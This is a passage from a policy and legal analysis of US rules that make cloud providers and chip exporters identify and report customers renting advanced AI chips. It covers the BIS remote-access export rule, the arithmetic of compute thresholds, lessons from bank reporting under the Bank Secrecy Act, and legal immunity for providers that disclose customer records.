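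CDT recommended that Commerce specify what evidence is enough to show that a customer is American, and require providers to destroy their copies promptly after confirming it. Investigators would lose very little information. An auditor needs to know that the provider checked and how, and a short note could record both.

How long providers should keep foreign customers' details is harder to decide. CDT warned that a large store of these details would attract the hackers the rule was meant to stop, and asked for fewer details and a shorter period than two years. However, victims sometimes discover an attack months after the attacker has closed the account. Commerce could have limited the damage from a breach by having providers delete identity documents early and keep only payment and log-in records, which investigators are most likely to need, for the full two years.

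Industry groups doubted that the checks would catch many attackers. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supported the aim but argued that flaws in the proposal would make it ineffective. Voci explained that attackers use stolen log-ins, prepaid cards and relay services, and can pass for Americans. But many of the 21 comments Commerce received when it first asked for views in 2021 supported broad record-keeping. The industry groups' objection is persuasive for someone renting a single server, but much less so for large AI customers, who would not pay for 60,000 chips with a prepaid card.

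The other main worry was that foreign customers would leave. Voci noted that foreign cloud companies generally do not verify identities, and that some European governments were already trying to favour their own providers. i2Coalition, which represents internet infrastructure companies, joined other associations in asking Commerce to reconsider. This risk also depends on the customer's size, because someone who wants one server can easily rent it elsewhere, while a developer looking for tens of thousands of advanced chips has far fewer choices. A high threshold would therefore protect most of providers' foreign business and most customers' privacy.

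Voci preferred to limit the identity checks to customers from countries of concern or, failing that, to exempt customers from allied countries and countries with US free trade agreements. Singapore has such an agreement, so the Singapore company would escape the checks if the provider looked only at where its customer was based. To apply the checks to it, the provider would have to find out where its ultimate parent was based, which would mean asking some questions of customers in friendly countries too.

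Voci suggested limiting the training reports to customers who used about 10²⁶ operations within three months on export-controlled chips. The provider would report the amount of computing and the type of equipment, which it already knows, and leave out the customer's training and security practices. The time limit would exclude customers who reached the total slowly through ordinary use.

The time limit would also be easy to exploit. Instead of using Heim and colleagues' 60,000 chips for 90 days, a developer could do the same training with 45,000 chips in 120 days and use at most three-quarters of the reportable amount in any three-month period. A six-month limit would catch that developer, but it would also lead to more reports on customers who were not training a large model.

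## Export licences that depend on customer information

A government that controls the sale of AI chips can ask who will use them before it allows the sale. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides whether companies may export advanced chips to restricted destinations and users. Applicants must supply the facts BIS needs, and BIS can refuse a licence if too much is missing. It can therefore get information about customers without serving a subpoena or suspecting a particular customer.

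Licensing also works on companies that American courts cannot easily reach. A data centre operator in Malaysia might ignore a US subpoena, but it will want more chips in a year or two, and US export controls cover the most advanced ones even after they leave the United States.

The SCA is less of an obstacle here than to standing reports, because the data centre gives its records to a chip supplier rather than the government. If a customer objected that the supplier was only passing the records on to the government, the customer's consent might answer the objection. A customer who can't get computing power without a licence has a good reason to consent, and consent to disclosure for one named licence application is more convincing than a clause in the terms of service. An operator with no American business may fall outside the Act, although its own country's privacy law may restrict what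 it can share.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so companies must comply while BIS collects comments. They need a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in about two dozen countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.

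Total processing performance (TPP) is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. It is the number of trillions of operations the chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Aggregate TPP is the total for a group of chips.

The 12 million can be spread over several "linked data centres", which share resources and workloads as one system. The links can be physical or digital, so an operator gains nothing by splitting a customer's chips between two connected sites. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators. It would struggle to train one model across all of them, but it could run trained models or separate experiments.

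The rule does not cover data centres in the United States because, as National Law Review points out, nobody has exported the chips inside them. The Singapore company's American provider therefore needs no licence under this rule to rent it a thousand chips in Virginia. A licence is necessary if the chips are in Malaysia, because the company's parent is in Shenzhen. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule has no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies.

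### What 12 million TPP amounts to

An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of 15,832 by National Law Review's figures, so 758 of them cross the threshold. So do 334 of the newer B200s, or 223 B300s. The Singapore company's thousand chips total 15.8 million TPP if they are H100s. The 2,304 B200s that ByteDance's subsidiary rented from Nscale in Norway total about 83 million, nearly seven times the threshold.

Dividing the H100's TPP by 16 gives its peak speed with 16-bit numbers, about 990 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilisation, 758 chips would perform:

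758 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

The 758 chips would need about ten and a half years (3.3 × 10⁸ seconds) to reach the 10²⁶ operations in the revoked Order 14110. Training with 8-bit numbers could halve that. Heim and colleagues' estimate of 60,000 H100s for 90 days implies that each chip does less useful work, so 758 chips would take nearly 20 years. A cluster that only just crosses the BIS threshold is therefore far too small for the training runs that Order 14110 covered.

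BIS has a different purpose: to keep restricted companies from using significant numbers of the chips at all. A few hundred chips are enough to adapt an existing model for military work or run one for many users. The low threshold suits that purpose, but it covers many more customers. To reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,000 H100s on the assumptions above, or 60,000 on Heim and colleagues' estimate, which is roughly 40 to 80 times BIS's threshold.

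The threshold is also low compared with earlier export policy. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and BIS never enforced, would have let each customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. In May 2025, BIS advised exporters to pay attention to data centres above 10 megawatts, whereas 758 H100s and their servers need only about one megawatt.

As worded, the rule's threshold applies to the computing power a customer can access, regardless of how long the customer uses it. Renting 800 H100s for a weekend puts a company above the threshold, but renting 700 for five years does not.

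Only customers connected to the listed countries can trigger the licence requirement, but an operator has to ask about ownership to identify them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that the rule is unclear about whether an operator must combine the computing power it provides to separate restricted customers. If it must, eight unrelated Chinese companies renting 100 H100s each would together trigger the requirement, and the operator would have to investigate customers renting far fewer than 758 chips. Operators may therefore have to question many customers even if they apply for few licences.

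### Questions that pass down the supply chain

Suppliers have to ask many of these questions even when they think they don't need a licence. To show that it didn't know of a restricted use, a supplier must obtain information about the data centre's customer checks and be able to give that information to BIS. Those checks should cover whether people or companies in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any customer. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier is presumed to know of a restricted use unless it resolves the doubt before going ahead.

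The rule can also apply when the customer is an intermediary. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that it covers a customer from an unlisted country that trains models for a company from a listed one, takes part in training them, or provides models to it. The last condition is very broad. A French developer that rents 800 H100s in Norway and sells a finished model to a Chinese retailer could apparently trigger the licence requirement, although no Chinese company uses the chips.

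Suppose a server maker is about to ship more machines to the data centre in Malaysia where a reseller has rented capacity for the Singapore company. The server maker asks the data centre about its customers, and the data centre has to ask the reseller. Until now the reseller could keep its customer list private, but doing so would now put the next shipment at risk, so the data centre has a strong reason to insist on disclosure. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that operators will need to change their contracts with customers, and that those customers will need to change their contracts with their own customers.

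BIS does not automatically receive all this information. A supplier that concludes it needs no licence keeps the evidence and provides it if BIS asks. The rule is also unclear about how much detail the supplier needs. It refers to information "regarding" the data centre's checks, which could mean a description of the data centre's procedures and a signed statement that restricted customers have less than 12 million TPP in total. A cautious supplier might demand the customer list instead.

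The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also use an "is informed" notice to tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular customer or transaction. The company then doesn't have to investigate all its customers to find the one BIS is worried about. This approach intrudes least on other customers, but BIS has to know which customer or transaction to name.

### Existing customers and past deals

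The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data centre bought its chips for permitted customers and later starts providing more than 12 million TPP to a restricted customer, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence. Whoever has the chips must get the licence, even if somebody else imported them.

Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence or face "future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates the deadline as 17 February 2027 and stresses that the operator must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. An operator could therefore apply correctly and on time and still have to cut off a customer because BIS was slow to decide. The deadline applies to operators providing a "significant volume" of computing power, which the rule does not define. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim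 Final Rule* (2026), it is reasonable to expect this to include anything above 12 million TPP.

Since November 2023, companies have needed a licence to export advanced chips "for" a company based in a listed country. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued in May, clarified that this covers exports to such a company's operations elsewhere, such as a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore. BIS now says the rule has also always covered chips for someone else's data centre, if the restricted company bought them or was to use more than half the computing power remotely. This test has no TPP threshold, so it could cover a small data centre with one main customer.

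BIS says companies that broke the older rule should submit a "voluntary self-disclosure", an admission that can reduce a penalty. This could give BIS a lot of information about past customers without subpoenas, but BIS is also asking companies to accept its disputed interpretation. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's statements about past deployments "significant but contestable", and Katten advises companies to speak to a lawyer before disclosing anything.

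### Reports that replace a licence

In two situations, a company can avoid the need for a licence by filing a report.

Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whatever the chips will be used for, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a high risk that buyers in these countries will pass chips on to restricted users. When the US-headquarters exception applies, the exporter files a monthly report instead. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the report must include the parties and their parent companies, the destination, any further end users, the type, total processing performance (TPP) and quantity of the chips, and the date of each transaction.

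BIS learns from these reports where the chips are and who owns them. The reports probably do not name the cloud customers who rent the chips, unless BIS decides that such a customer is an "end user" of the hardware. A report on an American company's data centre in Malaysia could therefore list every chip the Singapore company uses without naming the Singapore company. Such a report intrudes little on customers, and it would help an investigator decide which data centre to ask about its customers.

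The second report covers "commercial recommender systems", such as software that chooses which products or videos to show someone. A data centre can provide any amount of computing power for these systems if the supplier reports the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks it carried out. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for ranking, filtering or suggesting things. A system that also generates text, images or software does not qualify.

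This exception depends on what the customer is computing, which a cloud provider normally doesn't know. ByteDance's subsidiary might qualify if it used Nscale's chips only to recommend TikTok videos, but not if it also trained a video generator on them. Nscale couldn't tell the difference by counting chip-hours. The provider could ask the customer to sign a promise, or look for signs of training in power use and network traffic, but those signs might be ambiguous because recommenders also have to be trained. To be certain, the provider would need access to the customer's code. BIS created the exception because these systems pose less risk, but it could lead to more intrusive checks than the licence itself.

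Operators also cannot be sure they can rely on the exception. Katten found that BIS contradicts it in the introduction to the rule, where BIS says that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence.

### Lists of remote users

An earlier rule requires names more directly. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, covers chips going to China and Macau themselves. BIS had presumed that it would deny such licences, but the rule allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed, such as Nvidia's H200, if the exporter provides a long certificate.

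The exporter must list any intended remote users who will rent the chips if they or their ultimate parents are located in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. This applies to users of any size, including a start-up renting one chip. The exporter also sends BIS a description of how the recipient will keep out military users and other banned parties. If the certificate is missing, the presumption of denial applies again.

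Such a list is useful for checking names against intelligence about military suppliers, but it goes out of date quickly because a cloud provider gains customers every week. The rule sets no schedule for updating the list, although BIS could add one as a condition of a licence. Parts of the certificate are also hard to verify. The exporter has to establish that the recipient and its cloud customers will not transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees. An American chip seller cannot see what a Chinese data centre's customers do with their files.

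BIS expected about 100 more applications a year and estimated that a standard application takes 29.7 minutes, which seems very low for one that includes a customer list. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in December that Nvidia had stopped selling the licensed H200s, which may also keep the number of lists small.

The two rules give BIS different information about customers:

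| Filing or record | Who supplies it | Customers it covers | What BIS receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| November licence application | Chip supplier or data centre | Those linked to listed countries, above 12 million TPP | Facts about the deal, in practice including the customer's name |
| Evidence of customer checks | Data centre, through its supplier | Potentially every customer of a foreign data centre | Nothing unless it asks |
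| Monthly report | Exporter | Probably none | Location, ownership and number of chips |
| Recommender report | Exporter | Users of qualifying systems | Customer, aggregate TPP and checks made |
| January licence application | Exporter, with the recipient's help | Remote users linked to eight listed places, of any size | A list of names |

### Whether BIS can control rented computing

According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS said in a 2009 advisory opinion that renting out computing power was not an export, and it reaffirmed this view in 2014. BIS reasoned that the provider does not ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the customer.

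BIS now calls the November rule a "logical extension" of existing controls. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. BIS can argue that the rule controls chips and not cloud services. Export rules have long forbidden sales for particular uses, such as making missiles, and they define an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user.

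That argument is strong for new shipments, because BIS is only attaching a condition to a sale it already controls. It is weaker for chips that a data centre already owns. When an operator in Norway accepts a Chinese customer, the hardware does not move or change hands, so requiring a licence looks very much like controlling the computing service, which BIS used to say was outside its rules. WilmerHale also notes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

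BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would clarify its powers by adding remote access to the activities it can license and punish. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but it has not become law. WilmerHale takes BIS's support as a sign that the agency thought it needed the bill. That is reasonable but not conclusive evidence, since agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they think they already have. There was evidently some disagreement inside the government, since BIS's press release (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an unusual way for an agency to describe its own regulation.

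The bill could go further than the November rule. In June, Lawler tried to attach it to the annual defence bill through *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, with a definition covering a foreign person's network access to any item under US export jurisdiction. Chips in the United States are under that jurisdiction, so BIS could regulate foreign customers of clouds there. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), BIS could regulate only uses that could pose "a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The large American cloud providers would then have to reconcile licence applications with the SCA, probably by getting each customer's consent or having the customer apply.

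Another bill may strengthen BIS's position sooner. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House added provisions to the AI Overwatch Act on Chinese access through overseas data centres. Eastland reported that congressional leaders had cleared the act for inclusion in the final defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass.

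If Congress does not settle the question, a court might not do so soon. The 2018 Act exempts BIS from the main statute under which companies challenge federal regulations, so a challenger would need a narrower argument, for example that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers. Companies that depend on BIS for licences are also reluctant to sue it.

### Liability for failing to notice

A supplier can be liable for sending chips without a licence when it knows they are for a restricted use, and a data centre operator can be liable for starting such a use later. WilmerHale reads the rule as covering anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, which could include a landlord that provides only space and power. A landlord whose contract includes maintaining the tenant's servers should probably ask who is using them.

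"Knowledge" is about as broad here as in Commerce's January 2024 proposal, so deliberate ignorance is no defence. A supplier that asks sensible questions and receives convincing forged ownership papers probably does not have knowledge, but one whose customer will not answer is presumed to have it. Cases between these are harder. Suppose the Malaysian data centre reports that it has checked the reseller's identity and billing address but has not asked who the reseller's customers are. The data centre has answered honestly, but the supplier could not safely treat the answer as sufficient, because BIS has not said which checks are enough.

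The presumption comes close to liability for carelessness when a company has asked too few questions, although a supplier can rebut it by resolving the doubt. Lawler's amendment might have gone further, because it defined remote access as access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". But those words describe the foreign person's access, so it is unclear whether a provider would be liable for its own negligence.

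The maximum penalties are also similar to those in that proposal, so a mistake over a $20 million shipment could cost $40 million. The rule has no comparable penalty for asking customers for more information than needed, so companies are likely to ask for too much. Katten's advice to data centres includes screening all customers and their beneficial owners, getting statements about how they will use the chips, and reserving the right to audit them. It advises lenders to make their own checks.

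Several companies could hold copies of the same customer's ownership papers, and US export rules generally require businesses to keep records for five years. Confidentiality rules for licence filings would not stop a supplier's employee from misusing the supplier's own copy.

Some operators will find it cheaper to turn customers away than to investigate them. The customer checks cover ownership and control as well as headquarters. A Berlin start-up with a minority investor in Shanghai may need no licence to rent 20 chips, but its ownership could still worry an operator, who would earn too little from the rental to pay a lawyer to look into it.

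Operators are eager to keep large customers, but the presumption of knowledge gives them a reason to examine those customers closely, even when they depend on one customer as heavily as Nscale does. The rule is therefore likely to do the most good with large customers and the most unnecessary harm with small ones.

BIS could reduce that harm without raising the threshold. It could let operators accept a signed ownership statement from anyone renting fewer than, say, 75 H100s, and reserve fuller checks for larger customers. It could count separate customers together only if they share a parent company, which would stop a company from dividing its order among subsidiaries. And it could let suppliers rely on a data centre's certified totals instead of collecting customers' names. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

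## What bank reporting shows about usefulness and cost

American banks have sent the government automatic reports about their customers for more than fifty years under the Bank Secrecy Act, which the Supreme Court upheld in Shultz. No similar reporting on cloud customers has run long enough to judge, so bank reporting is the best evidence of what automatic reports achieve and cost. Banks send their reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, and 464 agencies can search them.

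### Amounts and suspicions

Banks file the currency transaction reports at issue in Shultz whenever a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day, however innocent the reason. The cloud equivalent would be a report on every customer renting more than, say, 10,000 chips.

A suspicious activity report depends on the bank's judgement. Under the rules summarised in FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), a bank must report transactions totalling $5,000 or more if it has reason to suspect that they involve a crime or an attempt to evade the reporting rules. It must also report them if they seem unusual for that customer and it can find no reasonable explanation. The cloud equivalent would be a report that a customer seems to be hiding its owners or training a model for cyberattacks. Egan and Heim's scheme uses both a computing threshold and a high-risk profile.

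### How often officials use the reports

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, financial institutions filed 21.5 million currency reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports. Agencies searched the database more than 63.9 million times, but that total doesn't show how many searches found anything useful.

Institutions filed about 167 million currency reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Law enforcement agencies opened 5.4% of them through FinCEN's search portal in that time. Even among the 2014 reports, which had been available for nine years, they had opened only 7.6%. Some agencies also keep copies on their own systems. When GAO included most of those systems for 2023, it found that agencies had opened less than 3% of the decade's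 reports that year.

These counts can overstate or understate how much the reports are used. If an investigator downloads 5,000 reports at once, all of them count as opened, but reading only the summaries on the search screen doesn't count. GAO also left out intelligence agencies.

From a survey that 60% of agencies answered, GAO nonetheless estimated that 96% of law enforcement agencies with direct access used currency reports. Both findings can be true because investigators mostly search the reports for names they already have. But an estimated 64% of agencies could have worked about as efficiently with suspicious activity reports instead.

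The best figures on whether reports start cases come from the criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. According to their figures, relayed by FinCEN, the main subject appeared in at least one report in 88.6% of the investigations they opened in fiscal 2025, but only 11.7% of investigations originated from a report. Of those that did, 89.3% began with a suspicious activity report and 9.2% with a currency report. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, estimates that the IRS opened 2,631 investigations in 2025, so about 28 would have begun with a currency report. The 88.6% figure is weaker evidence of usefulness than it looks, because a shop that banks a lot of cash will have currency reports whether or not its owner cheats on tax.

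The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, an industry study of 19 large banks in 2017, found that law enforcement contacted banks after a median of 4% of suspicious activity reports and an average of 0.44% of currency reports, among the banks that kept count. These figures understate use, since an investigator can read a report without calling the bank. FinCEN's own survey, in which about 90% of respondents said the data helped them find new leads, probably overstates use. FinCEN cautions that low response rates may make the results less useful.

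The currency reports' poor record at starting cases is only a partial guide to how well AI reports would work. A large cash deposit is a very weak sign of crime, whereas renting 60,000 chips is good evidence that a customer could do a very large training run. But a chip count is no better than a cash deposit at revealing a restricted foreign owner.

### What the reports cost

GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) estimated costs at 11 banks in 2018, a sample too small to represent the industry. A currency report cost between $3 and $12. A suspicious activity report cost between about $300 and $18,000, not counting monitoring software. The banks spent only about 7% of their suspicious activity reporting costs on completing and filing the forms, and most of the rest on monitoring and investigating alerts. One community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts, investigated 60 and reported nine.

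FinCEN has estimated that a suspicious activity report takes 1.98 hours. The Bank Policy Institute (2024) put it at 21.41 hours after surveying 15 banks with at least $100 billion in assets. Each bank divided the annual hours of everyone who handled alerts, investigations and filings by the number of reports it filed. The institute lobbies for banks, but its method seems to reflect the time required more accurately, because a bank has to check the cases it dismisses to find the ones it must report.

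The 11 banks GAO studied spent about as much on customer checks as on reporting. The checks averaged $15 per new account, and business accounts took staff about twice as long as personal ones. A cloud provider trying to identify who owns a Cayman holding company would spend far more than that average. Compliance accounted for about 2% of operating expenses at the three smallest banks but 0.6% at the three largest, so a rule covering every cloud provider would probably burden small providers most.

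Members of Congress arguing for lighter rules put the whole financial sector's cost of complying with the Act at $59 billion a year, in a letter summarised by the law firm Orrick (2026). That figure covers much more than reports.

### Defensive reports and closed accounts

A bank that misses a suspicious customer can face a heavy fine. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal 2025. An unnecessary report costs the bank much less, partly because federal law protects banks from lawsuits over their reports. Banks therefore have good reason to protect themselves by reporting doubtful cases. According to the congressional letter, their resources go into "liability mitigation" instead of finding real risks.

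The same caution leads banks to file more currency reports than they have to. Banks may exempt some low-risk customers, but representatives of large and regional banks told GAO that they rarely did so, because an exemption took more time and carried more compliance risk than filing the report. An exemption for cloud customers would have to be easier for providers to use than filing a report.

Banks report only a small share of the alerts they review, though. The 19 banks in the industry study reviewed roughly 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Cloud providers would also have a reason to limit their reporting that banks lack, as long as customers can sue them under the SCA for disclosing too much.

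Reports can harm customers even if no investigator reads them. The Cato Institute describes banks closing accounts after a customer attracts too many suspicious activity reports. Banks are not allowed to tell customers about these reports, so an innocent customer has no chance to correct a mistake. A compliance specialist told American Banker in August 2026 that consumers increasingly described closures with little or no explanation, although such complaints cannot show how many closures followed a report. In September, regulators including the NCUA (2026), which supervises credit unions, clarified that banks may discuss closures with customers even though the reports are secret.

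### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The Treasury has been trying to reduce low-value reporting. Under guidance from October 2025, a bank need not file a suspicious activity report merely because a transaction is close to $10,000 (Orrick, *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements*, 2025). Banks also don't have to document a decision not to file (NCUA, 2025).

In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed letting institutions move resources from lower-risk to higher-risk customers. Under the proposal, if a bank had properly set up its compliance programme, its regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious failures in running it. FinCEN also accepts that no institution can detect every illicit transaction, as National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* notes. The proposal would weaken the incentive to report defensively but leave reporting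 duties unchanged.

The $10,000 threshold for currency reports dates from 1972. GAO calculated that adjusting it for inflation would have raised it to about $72,880 by 2023. At that level, banks would have filed at least 90% fewer reports each year since 2014. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the department was considering raising thresholds and taking into account how long a bank has known its customer. In November, FinCEN withdrew a plan to collect identifying information on much smaller cross-border payments, according to Keely's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* (2026).

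In 2025, FinCEN cut the cash reporting threshold for certain financial businesses near the Mexican border to $200, then raised it to $1,000. By February 2026, 86 businesses had filed 700,000 reports, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Mom-and-pop stores affected by Trump admin's anti-money laundering measure*, which draws on reporting by The Guardian.

Inflation took 51 years to shrink the value of $10,000 about sevenfold. At the growth rates Egan and Heim cite, a fixed computing threshold would shrink by the same factor in relative terms in about one and a half to three years.

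### Why an accurate screen can produce mostly false reports

Suppose a cloud provider has 100,000 customers, of whom 20 are of concern. Its screening software catches 95% of those 20 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

true reports = 20 × 0.95 = 19

false reports = 99,980 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Only about one report in 54 is correct, and an agency now holds the names of 1,000 customers who did nothing wrong. Catching all 20 offenders would add only one correct report. For half the reports to be correct, the software could wrongly flag no more than about 0.02% of ordinary customers.

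Banks face an extreme version of this problem when they check customers and payments against US sanctions lists. The Bank Policy Institute found a median true-match rate of 0.00004%, or four in ten million.

Checking only large customers would greatly reduce false reports. If 200 customers rent enough chips to matter, and they include ten of the 20 the software is meant to find, the same software would produce nine or ten true reports and about two false ones. It would miss the other ten, and that gap would matter most to someone tracing cyberattacks.

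### Sending names to the banks

Under section 314(a) of the Patriot Act of 2001, the government tells banks whom it is looking for instead of asking them to report whoever seems suspicious. An agency with credible evidence that someone is involved in terrorism or money laundering gives the name to FinCEN. FinCEN sends it to financial institutions, which search their records and report only matches, generally within two weeks. The agency then learns which institutions have dealt with the person, but it still needs a subpoena or other legal process to get the account records.

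In fiscal 2025, FinCEN handled 1,065 requests about 6,883 people and organisations. The system covered 13,887 institutions, and FinCEN received 64,259 positive responses. If every institution searched for every name, only about one search in 1,500 produced a match. The searches made up about 1% or less of compliance costs at ten of the 11 banks GAO studied. The exception was a small credit union that searched by hand and needed about eight hours for each list.

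This method intrudes much less on ordinary customers, but it gives thousands of institutions the names of people who may be innocent, although cryptographic matching could hide those names. It also can only find people whom someone has already named. In GAO's 2024 survey, an estimated 66% of agencies could have used section 314(a) instead of currency reports, but only 25% could have done so with similar efficiency.

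Export-control officials could use a similar system for AI. They could send large cloud providers the names of companies they suspected of working for the Chinese military, along with known subsidiaries and owners. The search would still miss the Shenzhen parent of the Singapore company if the provider's records named only the reseller, so resellers would have to search their records as well. Company registration numbers would help identify matches, because a Chinese name can have several English spellings.

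### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

About 335,000 institutions and other filers send reports to FinCEN, but very few customers rent enough chips to train a leading AI model. Officials could read every report on these customers, so they would be unlikely to build up millions of unopened ones.

Banks also have a better idea of what to look for than cloud providers do. FinCEN published 12 alerts, advisories and similar documents in fiscal 2025, on subjects such as Chinese money-laundering networks, and investigators can learn from thousands of past convictions. There is no comparable record of suspicious AI training, most of which is legal. Splitting cash deposits to avoid a report is a crime, but a developer may split its work between cloud providers because no single provider has enough chips. For now, requiring providers to report large customers with unclear ownership seems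 more workable than requiring them to recognise suspicious training.

The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 limits federal agencies' access to bank records but exempts reports that another federal law or regulation requires. The Stored Communications Act has no such general exception, so a cloud provider it covers could not even confirm a match without a valid subpoena or a change in the law.

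## Legal protection for providers that share information

A cloud provider that shares customer records needs both permission to disclose them and protection from lawsuits over the disclosure, and a law can provide one without the other. The Stored Communications Act (SCA) has exceptions that make certain disclosures lawful, while some other US laws protect a company that obeyed a government order even if a court later finds the order unlawful.

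The main models of legal protection differ in what they cover, whether the provider must act in good faith, which claims they block and what they require in return.

| Law | Conduct covered | Good faith | Claims blocked | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCA, bar on suits | Supplying information under legal process | Not mentioned | All civil suits | Keep to the terms of the demand |
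| SCA, good-faith defence | Relying on an order, grand jury subpoena or statute | Required | Civil and criminal cases under any law | Heed signs that the demand is invalid |
| IEEPA | Acting under its regulations | Required | Liability in any court | Follow the regulation |
| Defense Production Act | Complying with a rule or order | Not mentioned | Damages and penalties | Follow the rule or order |
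| Bank Secrecy Act | Reporting suspicious activity | Courts disagree | Private claims, including contract claims | Report a possible violation |
| FISA, 2008 amendments | Helping intelligence agencies | Not mentioned | Civil suits in federal and state courts | Fit a category that the attorney general certifies |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | Sharing signs of cyberattacks | Not mentioned | All civil suits | Remove some personal data and use approved channels |

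### Obeying a demand

The SCA's bar on lawsuits covers providers of "wire or electronic communication service". Like the section on national security letters, it leaves out remote computing services, so a company that only rents out chips might not qualify. That company could still use the good-faith defence, which has no such limit.

A provider can act in good faith without investigating every subpoena it receives. In Sams v. Yahoo (2013), a customer sued Yahoo for answering a Georgia grand jury's subpoenas, which she said had no force in California. A federal appeals court sided with Yahoo because the subpoenas looked valid and nothing about them should have alerted the company to a problem. The court added that a provider loses the good-faith defence if it actually knows that a demand is invalid.

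IEEPA, the emergency-powers law behind Commerce's January 2024 proposal, has its own protection for anything a person does "in good faith" in reliance on its regulations. A provider that reported a foreign training run could have used this defence against a customer's SCA suit, so the provider's dilemma was less severe than critics of the proposal suggested. But the customer could have replied that IEEPA cannot authorise what the SCA forbids, and that a provider whose trade association had warned Commerce of the conflict was not relying on the rule in good faith. Still, a judge would probably have hesitated to punish a company for obeying a regulation when violating it could lead to prison.

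The Defense Production Act goes further, protecting people from damages and penalties for anything "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with a rule or order under the Act, even if a court later declares the rule or order invalid (50 U.S.C. § 4557). A developer reporting its own training runs under Executive Order 14110 would have had this protection. A president could also try ordering cloud providers to name their largest customers. If the order violated the Stored Communications Act, the providers could still claim immunity, and customers would lose both their privacy and their claim against the company that disclosed their records.

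In 1976 an appeals court also applied this protection to informal requests. Eastern Air Lines had sued McDonnell Douglas over late deliveries of jets, and the manufacturer blamed officials who had pressed it to put military orders first. The case concerned wartime supplies, so it only weakly supports a provider that hands over customer records after a phone call from an official.

Most of the Defense Production Act expires on 11 December 2026 under a stopgap law, according to the draft in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The Act's immunity section has no expiry date, so companies would still be protected from liability for complying with earlier orders even if the president could no longer issue most new ones.

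### Reporting a suspicion

Banks have immunity for reports that nobody specifically demanded. Under section 5318(g)(3) of title 31, a bank that reports a possible violation is not liable to any person under federal law, state law or a contract for making the report or for failing to tell the customer. The government can still fine the bank for breaking the law.

The statute doesn't mention good faith, and appeals courts disagree about whether to require it. In Lopez v. First Union (1997), a bank had given federal agents access to a customer's electronic transfers based only on "verbal instructions". The customer sued, partly under the 1986 law that contains the SCA. The Eleventh Circuit appeals court held that the bank needed a good-faith suspicion of a violation to claim immunity. In a companion case, a second bank had noticed unusual movements in some accounts and given investigators access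 to hundreds. The court refused to assume that suspicion about some customers justified disclosing the others' records.

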